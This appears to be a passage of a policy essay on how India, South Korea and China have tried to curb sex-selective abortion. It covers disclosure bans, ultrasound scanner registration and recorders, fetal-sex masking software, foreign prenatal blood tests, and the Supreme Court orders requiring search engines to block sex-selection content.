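Nobody has measured how many diagnoses are missed because of this. Phutke and colleagues acknowledge that the burden was "never extensively studied". Many rural health centres also lack doctors, and changing the Act would not fix that. Under the same national law, Tamil Nadu's health service trained more than 250 medical officers at over 125 primary health centres in basic obstetric ultrasound, so a state can do quite a lot without a new law.

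Large hospitals have had trouble too. *Stopping female feticide in India* (Tabaie, 2017) describes a 2016 survey of senior anaesthesiologists at eight teaching hospitals in Punjab. Anaesthesiologists use ultrasound to guide needles to nerves and large veins, but only two of the eight departments had the certification to use it. Another used a machine without certification. One doctor reported waiting nearly two years to register a machine. All eight knew the Act's purpose, but none could explain which of its rules applied to them.

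Tabaie's survey shows that the Act's rules restricted doctors whose work has nothing to do with pregnancy. Its eight interviews in one state can't give a national rate, and it did not measure harm to patients. Courts and officials have since eased some of these restrictions by exempting particular specialties. Eye doctors, for instance, are exempt, probably because their probes cannot image a fetus.

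### South Korea

In 1987, South Korea banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus. In official birth statistics, the sex ratio at birth rose from about 109 boys per 100 girls that year to 116.5 in 1990. The ratio later returned to normal, which makes South Korea the natural example for anyone who thinks such bans work, but the earlier rise does not fit that view very well.

The government then tightened the restrictions, and the ratio dropped to 112.4 in 1991. Park and Cho (1995), whom Nandi and Deolalikar cite, argued that the new measures had been effective. But by 1993 the ratio was back above 115. The lasting fall took more than a decade, with the ratio reaching about 106 in 2007. A threat to doctors' licences could have produced the quick drop in 1991, but the slow decline looks more like a change in what parents wanted. Chung and Das Gupta (2007) favour that explanation in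 *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*.

The Constitutional Court of Korea (2008) came to a similar view, holding that a total ban violated doctors' freedom to practise and parents' right to the information. To avoid a gap in the law, it left the ban in place until the legislature could amend it. Fox News' *South Korea relaxes ban on disclosure of fetal gender* (2008) reported that the court questioned whether disclosure was still leading to abortions, since the sex ratio at birth was already close to the natural level. From 2009, doctors could tell parents the sex of the fetus after 32 weeks of pregnancy, according to The Asia Business Daily.

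On 28 February 2024 the court struck down the rest of the ban by six votes to three, as The Korea Times' *Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional* (2024) reported. The majority accepted that the ban had been reasonable when the imbalance was severe. The criminal law on abortion could not prevent sex selection by itself then, so the state could treat disclosure as a likely step towards an abortion. According to the Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보, the majority believed that by 2024 women's position had improved and belief in equality had taken hold. The three dissenters objected to removing a protection for fetuses at once without replacing it.

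Abortion had already stopped being a crime in January 2021, and the legislature had passed no new law to regulate it (Nocera 2024, *Not Illegal, but not either legal*). The ruling therefore removed the last legal obstacle to sex selection by scan and abortion. The National Assembly deleted the provision on 2 December 2024, with 280 votes in favour and 6 abstentions (The Asia Business Daily, *Pink? Blue?*).

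The 2009 change was a poor test of whether the country still needed a ban, because very few abortions happen after 32 weeks. The 2024 repeal is a much better test. If the ban was still stopping parents from selecting sons, the ratio of boys to girls should rise among children born from late 2024 onwards. The Korean Medical Association did not expect a rise. It had told the court that sex selection had almost disappeared by the mid-2010s and that the ban no longer had an effect, according to Daum's *Why are Koreans not told their baby's sex?*.

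South Korea's ban may have kept the ratio from rising even higher in the 1990s while attitudes changed. This is hard to test because the ban applied to the whole country from the same date, so no region can serve as a comparison the way Maharashtra does in India. But the recovery is weak evidence that enforcement worked, and Korea's experience gives India little reason to expect a recovery from enforcement alone.

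### China and the current ratios

China banned sex-selective abortion in 1994 and tightened the rules in stages from 2001, with a more vigorous campaign in the middle of that decade. The census sex ratio at birth fell from 118.1 boys per 100 girls in 2010 to 111.3 in 2020. The ban may have contributed, but so may the end of the one-child policy, which let couples with a daughter legally try again and removed a reason to leave girls unregistered. By the 2010s some couples were avoiding the scan by sending blood samples abroad.

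These are recent official figures for the three countries, on both scales:

| | Period | Boys per 100 girls | Girls per 1,000 boys | Ban on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2022–24 | 108.9 | 918 | In force |
| China | 2020 | 111.3 | 898 | In force |
| South Korea | 2022 | 104.7 | 955 | Ended in 2024 |

NDTV reported the Indian figure, which comes from the Sample Registration System, a continuous official survey of births and deaths. India has about 23 million births a year, so the gap between 918 girls per 1,000 boys and the natural 952 means roughly 400,000 missing girls annually, three decades after Parliament passed the Act.

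India's ratio has probably risen, although its official series give different levels. *Cultural and Social Bias Leading to Prenatal Sex Selection* (Chakravarty, Dabla and colleagues, 2022) reports that the National Family Health Survey, a large household survey, found a ratio of 919 in 2015–16 and 929 in 2019–21. Another national figure, for 2022–23, is 933. It is hard to say how much the Act contributed to the rise, because the government also launched a national campaign in 2015 to encourage families to value daughters more.

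Progress can also reverse. In Haryana, a state next to Delhi with a long history of sex selection, the ratio rose from 900 girls per 1,000 boys in 2016 to 916 in 2023, then fell to 910 in 2024, its lowest in eight years, according to Singh's *Alarming drop*. In Maharashtra, where India's first ban began in 1988, the ratio rose from 876 to 899 in 2022–24 but was still among the five lowest of India's states. It rose to 910 in rural areas and fell to 885 in urban areas.

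## Control moves to the machine and the test, from 2003

Parliament amended the PCPNDT Act in 2003 to cover ultrasound machines, and regulators have since tried to control who owns them, where they are and what they record. A doctor can tell parents the sex of a fetus without leaving a trace, but machines are easier to track because somebody has to build, sell and install them.

### Who may buy and move a scanner

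A clinic has to register before it can buy a scanner. The seller must check the buyer's credentials and get a written promise that nobody will use the machine to determine sex, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *PCPNDT Act Reform*, a summary of the law by an Indian exam-coaching company. The machine must then stay at the approved address.

Sellers are in some ways better gatekeepers than doctors. There are far fewer of them, each sale produces an invoice, and a company that sells thousands of machines loses little by turning one buyer away. But the seller's control ends with the sale, and a scanner can last for many years and pass through several owners.

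Later rules tried to control machines after they were sold. From May 2011 officials could confiscate unregistered machines, and in February 2012 the government restricted portable scanners and mobile clinics, as the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told Parliament. In response, Maharashtra's health department told every district to stop using portable machines altogether, according to DNA's *Use of portable ultrasound machines banned*. Radiologists objected that bedridden patients need someone to bring the scanner to them.

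The courts mostly sided with the regulators. Radiologists had already challenged a ban on portable machines in Mumbai and lost. Bhaktwani (2012), in *The PC-PNDT act in a nutshell*, took the judgment to mean that a hospital could use a portable machine only inside the building where it was registered, which removes much of the benefit of its being portable. In *Deepak (Dr.) v. State Of Maharashtra*, the Bombay High Court held that a doctor who wanted to take a registered heart scanner to other premises would have to register those premises first.

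Old machines were a bigger gap. Until there is an effective rule on disposal, a clinic that upgrades has a working scanner it can sell. Garima (2018) reported in *Maharashtra* that the state issued its own guidelines on scrapping scanners in 2018 because the Act had no precise rules on disposal. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Proposed amendments to ensure disposal of equipment as per E-waste Rules, 2022* would make the supplier dispose of a clinic's old machine and sign a declaration promising to do so.

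### The silent observer

Kolhapur, a district in Maharashtra, had one of the lowest sex ratios in the state, at 839 girls per 1,000 boys. Its 250 scan centres performed more than 12,000 scans of pregnant women a month, each with its own Form F. The district magistrate, Laxmikant Deshmukh, argued in the Bombay High Court case *Imaging Association vs Union Of India* (2011) that his officials could not check all the forms. In March 2010 he asked every centre to fit a recorder, known as a silent observer, to its machine.

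Deshmukh wanted to catch doctors who scanned a woman without filing a form or filed one with false details, such as the wrong fetal age. The recorder saved video of every scan, so officials could compare the number of scans with the number of forms and check suspicious forms against the images. They planned to focus on women who already had daughters and women aged 35 or over.

The video stayed on the machine, under a seal. Reviewing it was slow because officials had to go to the clinic, copy the scans they wanted in the doctor's presence and ask another radiologist to look at them. Radiologists still challenged the scheme as an invasion of their patients' privacy. The court rejected the challenge in August 2011, largely because the recorder did not send images to anyone.

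The recorders seem to have made clinics report more scans. Centres in the district filed 9,902 forms in October 2009, 11,908 in June 2010 and 15,597 in May 2011, a rise of 58 percent in 19 months. Deshmukh also ordered clinics to file the forms online within 24 hours, but not until January 2011, so that order cannot have caused the first part of the rise.

It is much less clear that more girls were born. Deshmukh's lawyer told the court that the ratio had risen from 839 in May 2010 to 876 in January 2011. If those are figures for single months, the 37-point rise could easily be chance. A district of Kolhapur's size has roughly 5,000 births a month, so the 95% margin of error on a change between two months is about 67 points either way. Deshmukh told Down To Earth that the child sex ratio had risen by less, from 845 to 849. The magazine's article, *States turn to dubious technology for saving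 girl child*, also cites a UN Population Fund report that called the improvement "not significant".

Srivastava reports in *Maharashtra government's Silent Observer can do little to save girl child* that a committee appointed by the state government also found no significant effect, and called the device "useless" because people could easily detach it. A committee member quoted in DNA's *Silent observers fails to curb the underreporting of sonography* said, contrary to the headline, that the recorders had curbed unreported scans, but that the sex ratio had not changed.

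The two findings are consistent. A recorder can show that a scan took place and what was on the screen, but not what the doctor told the parents afterwards. Doctors may also see the fetus's sex while taking routine measurements, so an image that reveals it does not prove an offence. A doctor who used to hide illegal scans could keep doing them and start filing forms for them.

Hardly anyone looked at the recordings, either. At ten minutes each, 12,000 scans a month produce 2,000 hours of video. Only 10 percent of the doctors whom the UN Population Fund interviewed said that officials had ever copied images from their centres, and those doctors said it had happened only once. The activist Varsha Deshpande told Down To Earth that after 19 months the authorities had not charged any doctor in the district with disclosing the sex of a fetus.

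Maharashtra considered fitting recorders across the state but shelved the plan. DNA's *Pan-Maha Silent Observer plan put in cold storage* reports that the health minister gave two reasons: nobody had agreed whether the state or the clinics would pay about 30,000 rupees for each recorder, and only one company made the devices.

That company's next product, the Active Tracker, let officials monitor scans online and sent an alert if someone detached it. It spread to nine states, including Uttar Pradesh, where officials in Hapur district decided in 2016 to fit one to every scanner. Scroll.in's *How one Uttar Pradesh district is using technology to prevent female foeticide* found that the district's officials were not monitoring the images because they believed the device alone would frighten doctors. The company withdrew its engineer after the district withheld nine clinics' cheques in a dispute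 over service.

Doctors may really have been afraid to do the tests. A health worker whom Scroll.in calls Mamta had got an illegal test during an earlier pregnancy, but could not find a clinic willing to do one before she had her sixth child in January. She said doctors had become scared. But officials in Hapur had also raided an illegal centre and sealed several machines, so the trackers may not have been what scared them. A district official thought women were going to neighbouring districts for tests instead.

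In August 2016 the national Ministry of Health and Family Welfare met experts to review the trackers. They found too little evidence that the devices improved the sex ratio or helped identify offenders, and concluded that the data gave officials more work. The ministry had earlier told Parliament that districts could use such devices but it did not endorse any particular technology.

Phutke and colleagues think the idea deserves another try. They would allow the sale only of scanners with tamper-proof internal storage and a wireless connection, so that regulators could inspect a random sample of images remotely. In return, rural clinics would find it easier to get a machine. Internal storage would solve the problem of recorders being detached, and remote inspection would partly solve the problem of having to visit every clinic. The scanners would not record conversations, and Phutke and colleagues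 concede that the proposal would do nothing about unregistered machines.

### Portable scanners sold online

Those unregistered machines are now easy to buy. Mishra and Jain found in 2026 that sellers openly offered new and second-hand portable scanners online, often with little checking of the buyer's registration, and that others were sold on the black market. A basic machine costs about 200,000 rupees. Rajan Chaudhary, who runs the charity behind the desert sting in Rajasthan, said refurbished machines cost 60 to 70 percent less than new ones and work about as well for most routine purposes.

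Shabiya's family paid 25,000 rupees for a test. At that price, a 200,000-rupee scanner pays for itself after eight tests. Even a scanner that doesn't work properly can make money. Chaudhary said that the second-hand machine in the desert van was not fully functional and that the radiologist was deceiving people for easy money.

The radiologist also had a registered centre. The Bangalore activist Sumathi BG said it was common across India for a licensed doctor to keep one machine for inspectors to see and rent out a second, portable one. In Karnataka's Mandya district, unqualified operators from Bangalore and Mysuru set up portable scanners in small sugar factories among the cane fields, and agents brought them clients from far away. The police broke up one group in 2023, another appeared within months, and officials uncovered more in 2025. The police could not find out where the scanner had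 come from.

Several cases in 2026 followed the same pattern:

- In June, a member of Maharashtra's state assembly described a network in Pune district in which a man with no medical training allegedly used portable machines with the help of some doctors, according to ANI's *Daund MLA Rahul Kul Demands Stricter PCPNDT Act Amendments* (2026).
- In July, police arrested four people in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, over scans in a moving car, as the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) reported.
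- In October, officials acted on information that people were taking pregnant women from Karnataka across the border into Maharashtra for illegal scans and, allegedly, abortions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Officials Bust Alleged Foetal Sex Determination Racket in Maharashtra* (2026).

The October case casts doubt on whether stricter rules on sales will be enough, since a scanner bought in a lax state can be used in a strict one. The Delhi activist Sabu George told Mishra and Jain that Maharashtra is one of the stricter states on selling ultrasound machines, and that Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Rajasthan lag behind.

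Clinics are easier to supervise than portable scanners because an inspector knows where to find them and which doctor is responsible. A portable scanner can move between villages in a day, and if the police seize it, its operators can buy another. Resale also makes scanners harder to trace. The manufacturer may have checked the first buyer carefully, but someone who later resells the scanner privately has no licence to lose and may never see the new buyer again.

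Nobody knows how many of these machines there are. Experts told Mishra and Jain that the government had made little sustained effort to measure the market. Online marketplaces would be an obvious place to start controlling sales, since there are far fewer marketplaces than sellers and they can remove listings or require proof of registration. Devendra Kumar Dhama, who runs a girls' rights charity, wants oversight of these platforms and closer tracking of sales. Those measures would help control sales to new buyers, but they would not find scanners that people already own or stop sales between acquaintances.

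The network in Pune also suggests that the machine was not the only obstacle. Its alleged organiser had a scanner but still involved doctors, who may have read the scans or only performed abortions.

### Building the ban into the machine

If regulators can't keep track of every scanner, manufacturers could build scanners that do not show the sex. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images* (2021), Borundiya, Navruzyan and colleagues trained software to find the part of an image that reveals the sex and cover it during the scan. They used about 3,600 images, 72 percent of which contained nothing that needed covering.

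A specialist then looked at 100 images the software had processed and could identify the sex in five of them, all of which it had failed to mask. The software also covered something it should have left visible about six times per 1,000 images.

These are good results for single images, but a scan is a video, and the parents need only one clear frame. If the software missed 1 percent of the frames it should mask, and the misses were independent, a scan with 100 such frames would have a 63 percent chance of showing at least one unmasked (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real misses probably cluster, which would lower that figure. Borundiya and colleagues reduced misses by 85 percent in four stretches of video by keeping a mask in place while the picture stayed similar. The same rule would also keep a wrong mask on screen longer, and that mask might hide something a doctor needs to see.

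The software was trained to mask images of fetuses from public pregnancy forums, and Borundiya and colleagues warn against taking their results as a guide to performance in clinics.

The scanner forms the whole image before the software masks part of it, so even a perfect mask requires a rule about who can see the original. Borundiya and colleagues would allow an authorised medical practitioner to see it. In a city clinic this would bring back the old problem, since this is the person the parents are trying to persuade to reveal the sex. The exemption makes more sense in a village where a nurse performs the scan and only a distant specialist, who would not meet the family, can remove the mask. The machine could also log each removal.

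If the exemption were removed, doctors would miss some diagnoses. They need to know the sex when they suspect certain congenital anomalies or disorders of sexual development, a past president of India's radiology association told South First (*When ultrasounds go 8K, India's sex-selection ban faces new test*, 2026). A permanent mask would also hide abnormalities in the covered area. Families affected by these conditions would have to travel to a hospital with an unmasked machine, and would do so only if someone realised they needed to.

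The Association of Healthcare Providers of India, which says it represents nearly 15,000 hospitals, has asked leading ultrasound manufacturers to develop software that masks the sex of the fetus. In ThePrint's *Ultrasound that doesn't reveal sex of foetus in the works*, its director general says trained technicians could then perform scans where there is no radiologist, which he expects would reduce deaths among mothers and infants. India has only about 20,500 registered radiologists. A Delhi radiologist quoted in the article thinks the project is feasible and estimates that perhaps 10 percent of ultrasound scans are for pregnancy.

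The hospitals would still need a change in the law, because the Act restricts who may perform scans, regardless of what the machine displays. They may also need permission for the software. Bharadwaj KSS, the founder of a company that makes AI for X-rays and other scans, told South First that regulators had ruled out diagnostic AI for ultrasound. The only approved programs sharpen pictures of the fetus's face for parents. He said that a program trained on existing collections of scans might have learned to recognise sex, even if it never reported it. South First points out that India therefore goes without software that could help less experienced staff and find heart defects and other abnormalities earlier.

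Masked machines would do little to reduce the existing market in illegal tests, because sellers would keep their old scanners. A second-hand machine without a mask might even become more valuable. The case for masking therefore depends mainly on the care it would make possible in places that now have no scanner, and much less on the illegal tests it would prevent.

### Tests analysed in another country

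Non-invasive prenatal testing examines fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood, mainly to look for chromosomal conditions, but it also identifies the sex with about 99 percent accuracy. The laboratory learns the sex without seeing the parents and can leave it out of the report, so the doctor who does see them cannot disclose it. A government also has far fewer laboratories than scan clinics to inspect.

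India forbids its laboratories to report the sex of a fetus. But a blood sample is small enough to post, and Bowman-Smart and colleagues note that Indians first used these blood tests through home kits sent to laboratories in the United States, where reporting the sex is legal. India can still prosecute people within its borders who arrange an illegal test, but it can't inspect or suspend the foreign laboratory.

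In 2019, Bowman-Smart and colleagues thought the test's cost had kept its effect on India's sex ratio small, and they described the evidence linking the test to sex-selective abortion as largely anecdotal. The most suggestive figures come from the Australian state of Victoria, where parents may learn the sex. In 2011–15, as the test was becoming available, among mothers who already had a child, those born in China had 125 boys per 100 girls and those born in India had 122. Both ratios were higher than in previous years, but these parents could also use ultrasound, so the figures don't show which test they relied on.

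Genetic data are even easier to move than blood. Press reports in late 2025 described British IVF patients who obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent the data to companies abroad that score embryos for traits such as height and predicted intelligence. British clinics may not choose embryos on that basis. The clinic had done a permitted test, and the scoring that British rules prevent took place on a foreign company's computers. Stopping this would mean withholding patients' own data from them, which is harder to justify than forbidding a laboratory to report one result.

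### The 2026 debate on handheld scanners

In June 2026 The Hindu, a national newspaper, published an opinion article calling for looser ultrasound rules. SuperKalam's *Revisiting India's ultrasound laws* (2026) and Vajiram & Ravi summarise it for exam candidates. The article opens with a 45-year-old woman in rural Assam who found a lump in her breast but would not travel two hours to a cancer hospital. By the time she went, the cancer was advanced, and she died six months later. A health worker with a handheld scanner might have found it earlier, but using one outside a registered facility is a crime punishable by at least three months in prison.

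The article proposes legalising community scans with high-frequency linear probes. These probes work well for tissue near the skin but, the article argues, physically cannot image a fetus well enough to determine its sex. India already accepts this reasoning for eye doctors. However, the exemption would have to cover the whole device, because a scanner that accepts other probes could be used for ordinary pregnancy scans once the health worker left.

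It also asks for rules on AI-assisted ultrasound. It cites a pilot study in which people with minimal training scanned women's breasts and software analysed the results, correctly flagging every confirmed cancer. That result does not show how many healthy women would be sent to hospital because of the software. Some of these systems can produce a report without displaying or storing the full image. For breast scans this seems safer than a mask, because the health worker would have no hidden original to uncover. Regulators would still need to test what else the device could be made to report.

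Official action in 2026 has mostly favoured stricter enforcement. In the *Dr. Ramesh* case in June, the Supreme Court wanted strict enforcement to continue until attitudes towards girls change, as The Pioneer's *Strict enforcement of PCPNDT Act needed* (2026) reported. A minister in Maharashtra responded to the Pune case by promising to seek a tougher Act, and in September the state set up a task force to increase surveillance of scan centres and abortion clinics, according to Prokerala's *Maha govt sets up task force* (2026). South First doubts that any politician wants to be responsible for relaxing the ban. If breast scanners cannot image a fetus, exempting them would be the easiest change to defend, because it would not add any machines that can reveal a fetus's sex.

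## Search engines are ordered to refuse, 2008–2017

By 2008 some companies were advertising fetal sex tests online. In March that year India's health minister told Parliament that foreign companies were advertising tests for use at home. Kits from the United States and Canada were also on sale in some markets in Punjab for 15,000 to 20,000 rupees, according to the Indo-Asian News Service's *Pre-natal Tests on Net a Threat* (2008). India could not inspect the foreign sellers, but many customers would find them through Google, Yahoo or Microsoft, whose Indian subsidiaries had to obey Indian courts.

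Sabu Mathew George, the Delhi activist, petitioned the Supreme Court in the same year, and the case took more than nine years. Chief Justice Dipak Misra lists George's requests in *Dr. Sabu Mathew George versus Union of India and others* (2017). George wanted the government to block websites that promoted sex selection, and he wanted the three companies to stop carrying such promotion and to display the Court's directions on their front pages.

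### What Section 22 bans

George relied on Section 22 of the PCPNDT Act, which forbids anyone to advertise a place where parents can have the sex of a fetus determined or selected. It also forbids "any advertisement in any manner" about determining or selecting sex by any means, "scientific or otherwise", so it covers tests whether or not they work. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees. If a company commits the offence, the people in charge of its business are guilty too, unless they prove that they did not know about it or that they took all due care to prevent it.

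The dispute was over whether Section 22 covered ordinary search results, which nobody pays Google to show. Nobody disputed that it covered paid advertisements. The section defines an advertisement as including "any notice, circular, label, wrapper or any other document", on the internet or elsewhere. The government read this to cover any message that leads to sex determination. The companies replied that an advertisement is a commercial communication, and Google said that search results, videos, blogs and images fell outside the section.

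The companies seem to have had the stronger argument on the wording. The definition lists forms that an advertisement can take, but a document still has to advertise something. If any document about sex determination counted, medical textbooks would be illegal. The commercial reading may be too narrow, though, because someone can promote a clinic without being paid for it. Legally India's *The Supreme Court hears Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India* reports that Microsoft's lawyer suggested a test between the two readings, in which a court should ask, even on the broadest definition, whether the material was meant to solicit sex-selective abortions. The Court never adopted this test or any other.

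### From advertisements to searches

Blocking advertisements was fairly easy, because a company has to submit an advertisement before it runs and the search engine can check it first. A search engine has no such relationship with the owners of most of the pages in its results. According to *No sex determination ads on Google, Yahoo, Microsoft* (Sachdeva, 2010), Google already kept a list of keywords that would not bring up advertisements for users in India, and regularly added to it.

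In January 2015 the Court ordered the three companies not to carry advertisements that broke Section 22, and to post the order on their policy and terms-of-service pages. George complained that hardly anyone reads those pages and that the advertisements were still appearing. By July 2016 the judges wanted much more than the refusal of advertisements. In the Supreme Court of India's *Sabu Mathew George versus Union of India & Ors* (2016), they sought steps to ensure that "nothing goes through the search engines that violates any legislation".

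The government then sent the companies a list of questions, and the Supreme Court of India reproduced their answers in its order of 19 September 2016. All three agreed to show a warning above the results of relevant searches and to stop autocomplete from suggesting such searches. None would put the Court's order on its home page. Google undertook to review and expand the list of forbidden terms, Microsoft wanted the government to supply new terms, and Yahoo said it added terms when someone reported a violation.

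Yahoo's Indian subsidiary also pointed out that an American company ran Yahoo's main website, and that the subsidiary had no control over an independent American search engine the government had apparently asked about. Someone whose search engine refuses can open another in seconds, far less time than a patient needs to find another doctor after one refuses to disclose the sex.

### The 42 phrases

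At the September hearing, the government's lawyer, the Solicitor General, produced a "proposed list of words". A search for anything on it would bring up a warning and no results, which the Court called "auto block". Many of the list's 42 phrases are minor variations on one another. For example, ten contain "gender selection", with endings such as "clinics" or "service".

One entry is "Prenatal diagnostic". Prenatal diagnosis is the ordinary medical term for testing a fetus for disease, which the Act expressly allows. A woman whose doctor had recommended a test for a genetic disorder could have found her search blocked. So could anyone looking up the Act by its full name, the Pre-conception and Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, if the software ignored the hyphen. The list also includes "Gender test", a phrase newspapers have used for the sex testing of athletes.

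The list was also too narrow. All 42 phrases were in English, which most Indians do not speak. Even in English, a question with three parts, each of which can be worded ten ways, has 1,000 versions. Google told the government that the blocked terms had "vast numbers" of permutations and combinations. Adding phrases would catch more versions, but the short, general phrases that catch the most also block the most lawful searches.

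The companies had clearly promised to restrict advertisements and autocomplete, but they probably never applied the list to ordinary results. In November 2016 George's lawyer, Sanjay Parikh, gave the Court eight searches that still brought up advertisements or information about sex tests. All eight contained a phrase from the list, and one consisted only of a listed phrase.

Some of the eight were about home remedies that cannot reveal the sex of a fetus. Section 22 covers these because of the words "or otherwise", which makes some sense because a couple who believe a false result may still act on it.

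A fixed list also lets a company deny responsibility for anything not on it. When Parikh showed the judges more websites in February 2017, Microsoft's lawyer replied that the list did not cover them, so they could not be a violation. The previous September, the companies had told the Court that they would block forbidden material even when someone reached it with words not on the list, but only after someone reported it to them. The judges had found that hard to accept and ordered the companies to develop their own procedure for finding such material.

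### Who has to find the forbidden pages

On 16 November 2016 the Supreme Court of India added a complaints system. It ordered the government to set up a national office, called the Nodal Agency, and publicise it on television, radio and in newspapers. Anyone could report a search result to the agency, which had to notify the search engine immediately. The company then had 36 hours to delete the result. The judges called this an interim arrangement while the debate over Section 22 continued.

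The companies objected to doing more than this because of *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 case about the law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's material. The Supreme Court held that a company loses this protection only if it fails to remove material after a court order or government notice. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate.

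Three months later, the Supreme Court of India went further anyway and told each company to appoint an "In-House Expert Body", in its order of 16 February 2017 in *Sabu Mathew George versus Union of India & Ors*. These experts had to delete, on their "own understanding", anything that violated the "letter and spirit" of Section 22. If unsure, they could ask the Nodal Agency and follow its advice.

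This made the companies responsible for detection, Kraakman's fourth condition. Unlike a doctor, who only has to stay silent, a search engine has to distinguish pages that promote sex tests from news reports, medical advice, campaign material and court judgments that use the same words. The February order required the companies to do this while the meaning of "advertisement", the word they had to apply, was still in dispute before the same judges.

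Legally India reports that lawyers at the hearing warned that authors and researchers might sue the companies for removing lawful work. The threat of such suits was probably small compared with that of prison for a company's managers, so a cautious expert would delete too much. *Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, an entry in WILMap, Stanford's database of internet liability law, similarly warns that automatic blocking could catch legitimate information on reproductive rights and sexual health. It also notes criticism that the Nodal Agency had no procedure for reviewing its decisions, unlike the government's usual system for blocking websites.

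CYRILLA's *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India*, an entry in a database of digital rights law, concludes that the duty to remove material without notice directly contravened *Shreya Singhal*. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017) objected that the orders were undermining free expression online. The judges appear to have thought that *Shreya Singhal* was different because it concerned a criminal offence, but this distinction is weak because a breach of Section 22 is also a crime.

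### The right to know

Google made its broadest argument in an affidavit that the judges read at the February hearing. It said that the law bans many activities, including murder and using bombs, but information about all of them is widely available in print and online. Google argued that making an act illegal does not mean everyone in the world is "disentitled from having any form of information about the subject". It added that removing such information would violate the constitutional right to free speech, which includes the right to know.

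The Solicitor General replied that this contravened Section 22 and that the Constitution did not protect it. Google's lawyer quickly assured the Court that the company did not intend to disobey Indian law, and promised an affidavit to clarify its position.

Google was right that a ban on an act does not normally ban information about it. Its examples were not very similar to this case, however, because the PCPNDT Act works by controlling information, and a couple who want a test may lack only a seller's address. That is a reason to remove pages that help people get a test, but not pages that explain how prenatal testing works or argue that the ban is wrong.

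The Supreme Court of India moved some way towards this position on 13 April 2017. Parikh had found a page about sex determination among the results for "Medical Tourism In India". The companies said that the search itself was harmless and that the government could have the page blocked. The Court clarified that people were free to make such a search so long as the content they found did not defeat Section 22. The judges wrote that the Court's orders restrained only violations of that section, and that freedom of expression included the right to know.

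After this clarification, the list of phrases was hard to justify, since a phrase shows what someone typed and not what is on the page, but the judges did not withdraw the list. They also recorded several promises by the companies, mainly never to carry advertisements for sex selection and to block offending material when a national or state official reported it to them. *Shreya Singhal* already required something close to the second promise, so the companies had not given up much.

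### Ten complaints

The Nodal Agency's record for February to early December 2017, published by the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, lists ten complaints. The agency judged that six concerned violations and two did not. Of those two, one was about a book for sale online that argued for legal sex determination, and the other was about an article reporting research findings. Their dismissal suggests that the agency was applying Section 22 more narrowly than the government's lawyers wanted.

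The office could not decide the remaining two complaints. One concerned a page in Marathi, the main language of Maharashtra, which the office had translated with Google's software. The translation lost the meaning, and the office passed the complaint to the state.

These are the outcomes for the six violations:

| Subject | Outcome in the record |
|---|---|
| A Facebook post | No longer available |
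| YouTube videos | Blocked |
| Search results | Addresses still listed |
| A YouTube video and search results | Video blocked, addresses still listed |
| A YouTube video and search results | Video blocked, addresses still listed |
| Results on Google, YouTube, Yahoo and Microsoft | None recorded |

The office was often slower than the companies. Two people emailed it on 18 and 22 February, and it did not open their messages until 3 March. A separate list of removals shows a request on 30 March about seven YouTube videos, apparently prompted by one of those complaints. Google disabled six of them in India the next day and left the seventh up. Google also acted within a day on three requests in April, covering three websites and a YouTube channel. The 36-hour limit applied only after a company had been notified, so it did not cover delays in the office.

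Ten complaints in about ten months is very few for a country of India's size, and George himself sent the last one on 4 December, nine days before the final hearing. Probably few people knew about the office or wanted to spend time reporting web pages, and couples looking for a test had no reason to report a page that offered one. It is less likely that little forbidden material was left, since eight searches had been enough to find some a year earlier.

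### The final judgment

At the hearing on 13 December 2017, Parikh said the Nodal Agency had not been effective and the companies could remove the material but chose not to. He relied on a statement about Google's systems. In 2014 Google had rejected more than 428 million advertisements, most before anyone saw them, and the great majority of its enforcement came from its own checks rather than outside complaints. Google's lawyer answered that parts of the statement were irrelevant because they did not concern paid advertisements, although the figures were plainly about advertisements. The government's lawyer said the agency notified the search engines of every complaint and they removed the content, but the agency's record showed addresses still listed in three of the six cases.

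The judges did not decide who was right. Misra wrote that the companies had to "find out a solution", whether or not those parts were relevant, and that the Court had no opinion on what kind of solution it should be. The judgment ends with these directions:

- The Nodal Agency and a government expert committee were to meet within six weeks, with help from Parikh and his team.
- The three companies had to attend, put forward suggestions in writing and cooperate "instead of taking a contesting stand".
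- The respondents had to adopt any concrete suggestion that George made.

The Court then closed the case, leaving George free to file a new petition if he had further complaints. It did not define "advertisement", explain how its orders fitted with *Shreya Singhal*, or penalise anyone. WILMap describes the judgment as imposing automatic blocking of roughly 40 search terms, but the judgment lists them only in a long quotation from the earlier orders. The duty the judges stated in their own words was that the companies are "obliged under law to find solutions" if forbidden material appears.

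The committee met six weeks later, on 24 January 2018. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-natal Sex Determination* (2018), an answer to Parliament, says the companies were called in to discuss and commit to better ways of blocking such content automatically. The ministry did not report what, if anything, the companies agreed to do.

### Videos, kits and apps since 2017

The next well-known case involved YouTube videos rather than search. In May 2024 Irfan, a popular YouTuber from Tamil Nadu, posted a video of his wife having a sex determination test in Dubai, where it is legal, and another revealing the result. The state health department sent him a notice and asked the cyber crime police to have the video taken down, according to The News Minute's *Tamil YouTuber Irfan faces backlash for sex determination test*. India TV (2024) reported that he removed it himself after public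 criticism. The department argued that announcing the sex of a fetus would reduce births of girls. This argument goes well beyond commercial advertising, although a video of a famous couple having the test abroad could encourage others to do the same.

That November, a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing about videos that promote gender prediction. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's reply, *Gender Prediction on Social Media Platform* (2024), cites Section 22, the Nodal Agency, the search engines' in-house experts and the public notices about the agency, all of which date from 2017 or earlier. The reply gives no figures for complaints or removals and mentions no measure aimed specifically at video.

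In August 2026 the ministry sent Google two notices about an American brand of home fetal sex test that is not officially sold in India. It listed three searches that led to the brand's website and asked Google to stop showing the links. One search consisted of three everyday words, too common to put on a blocklist. Vengattil reported for Reuters on 8 September that all three searches still led to the site a month later. If the 36-hour rule from 2016 still applied, Google had missed the deadline by about four weeks.

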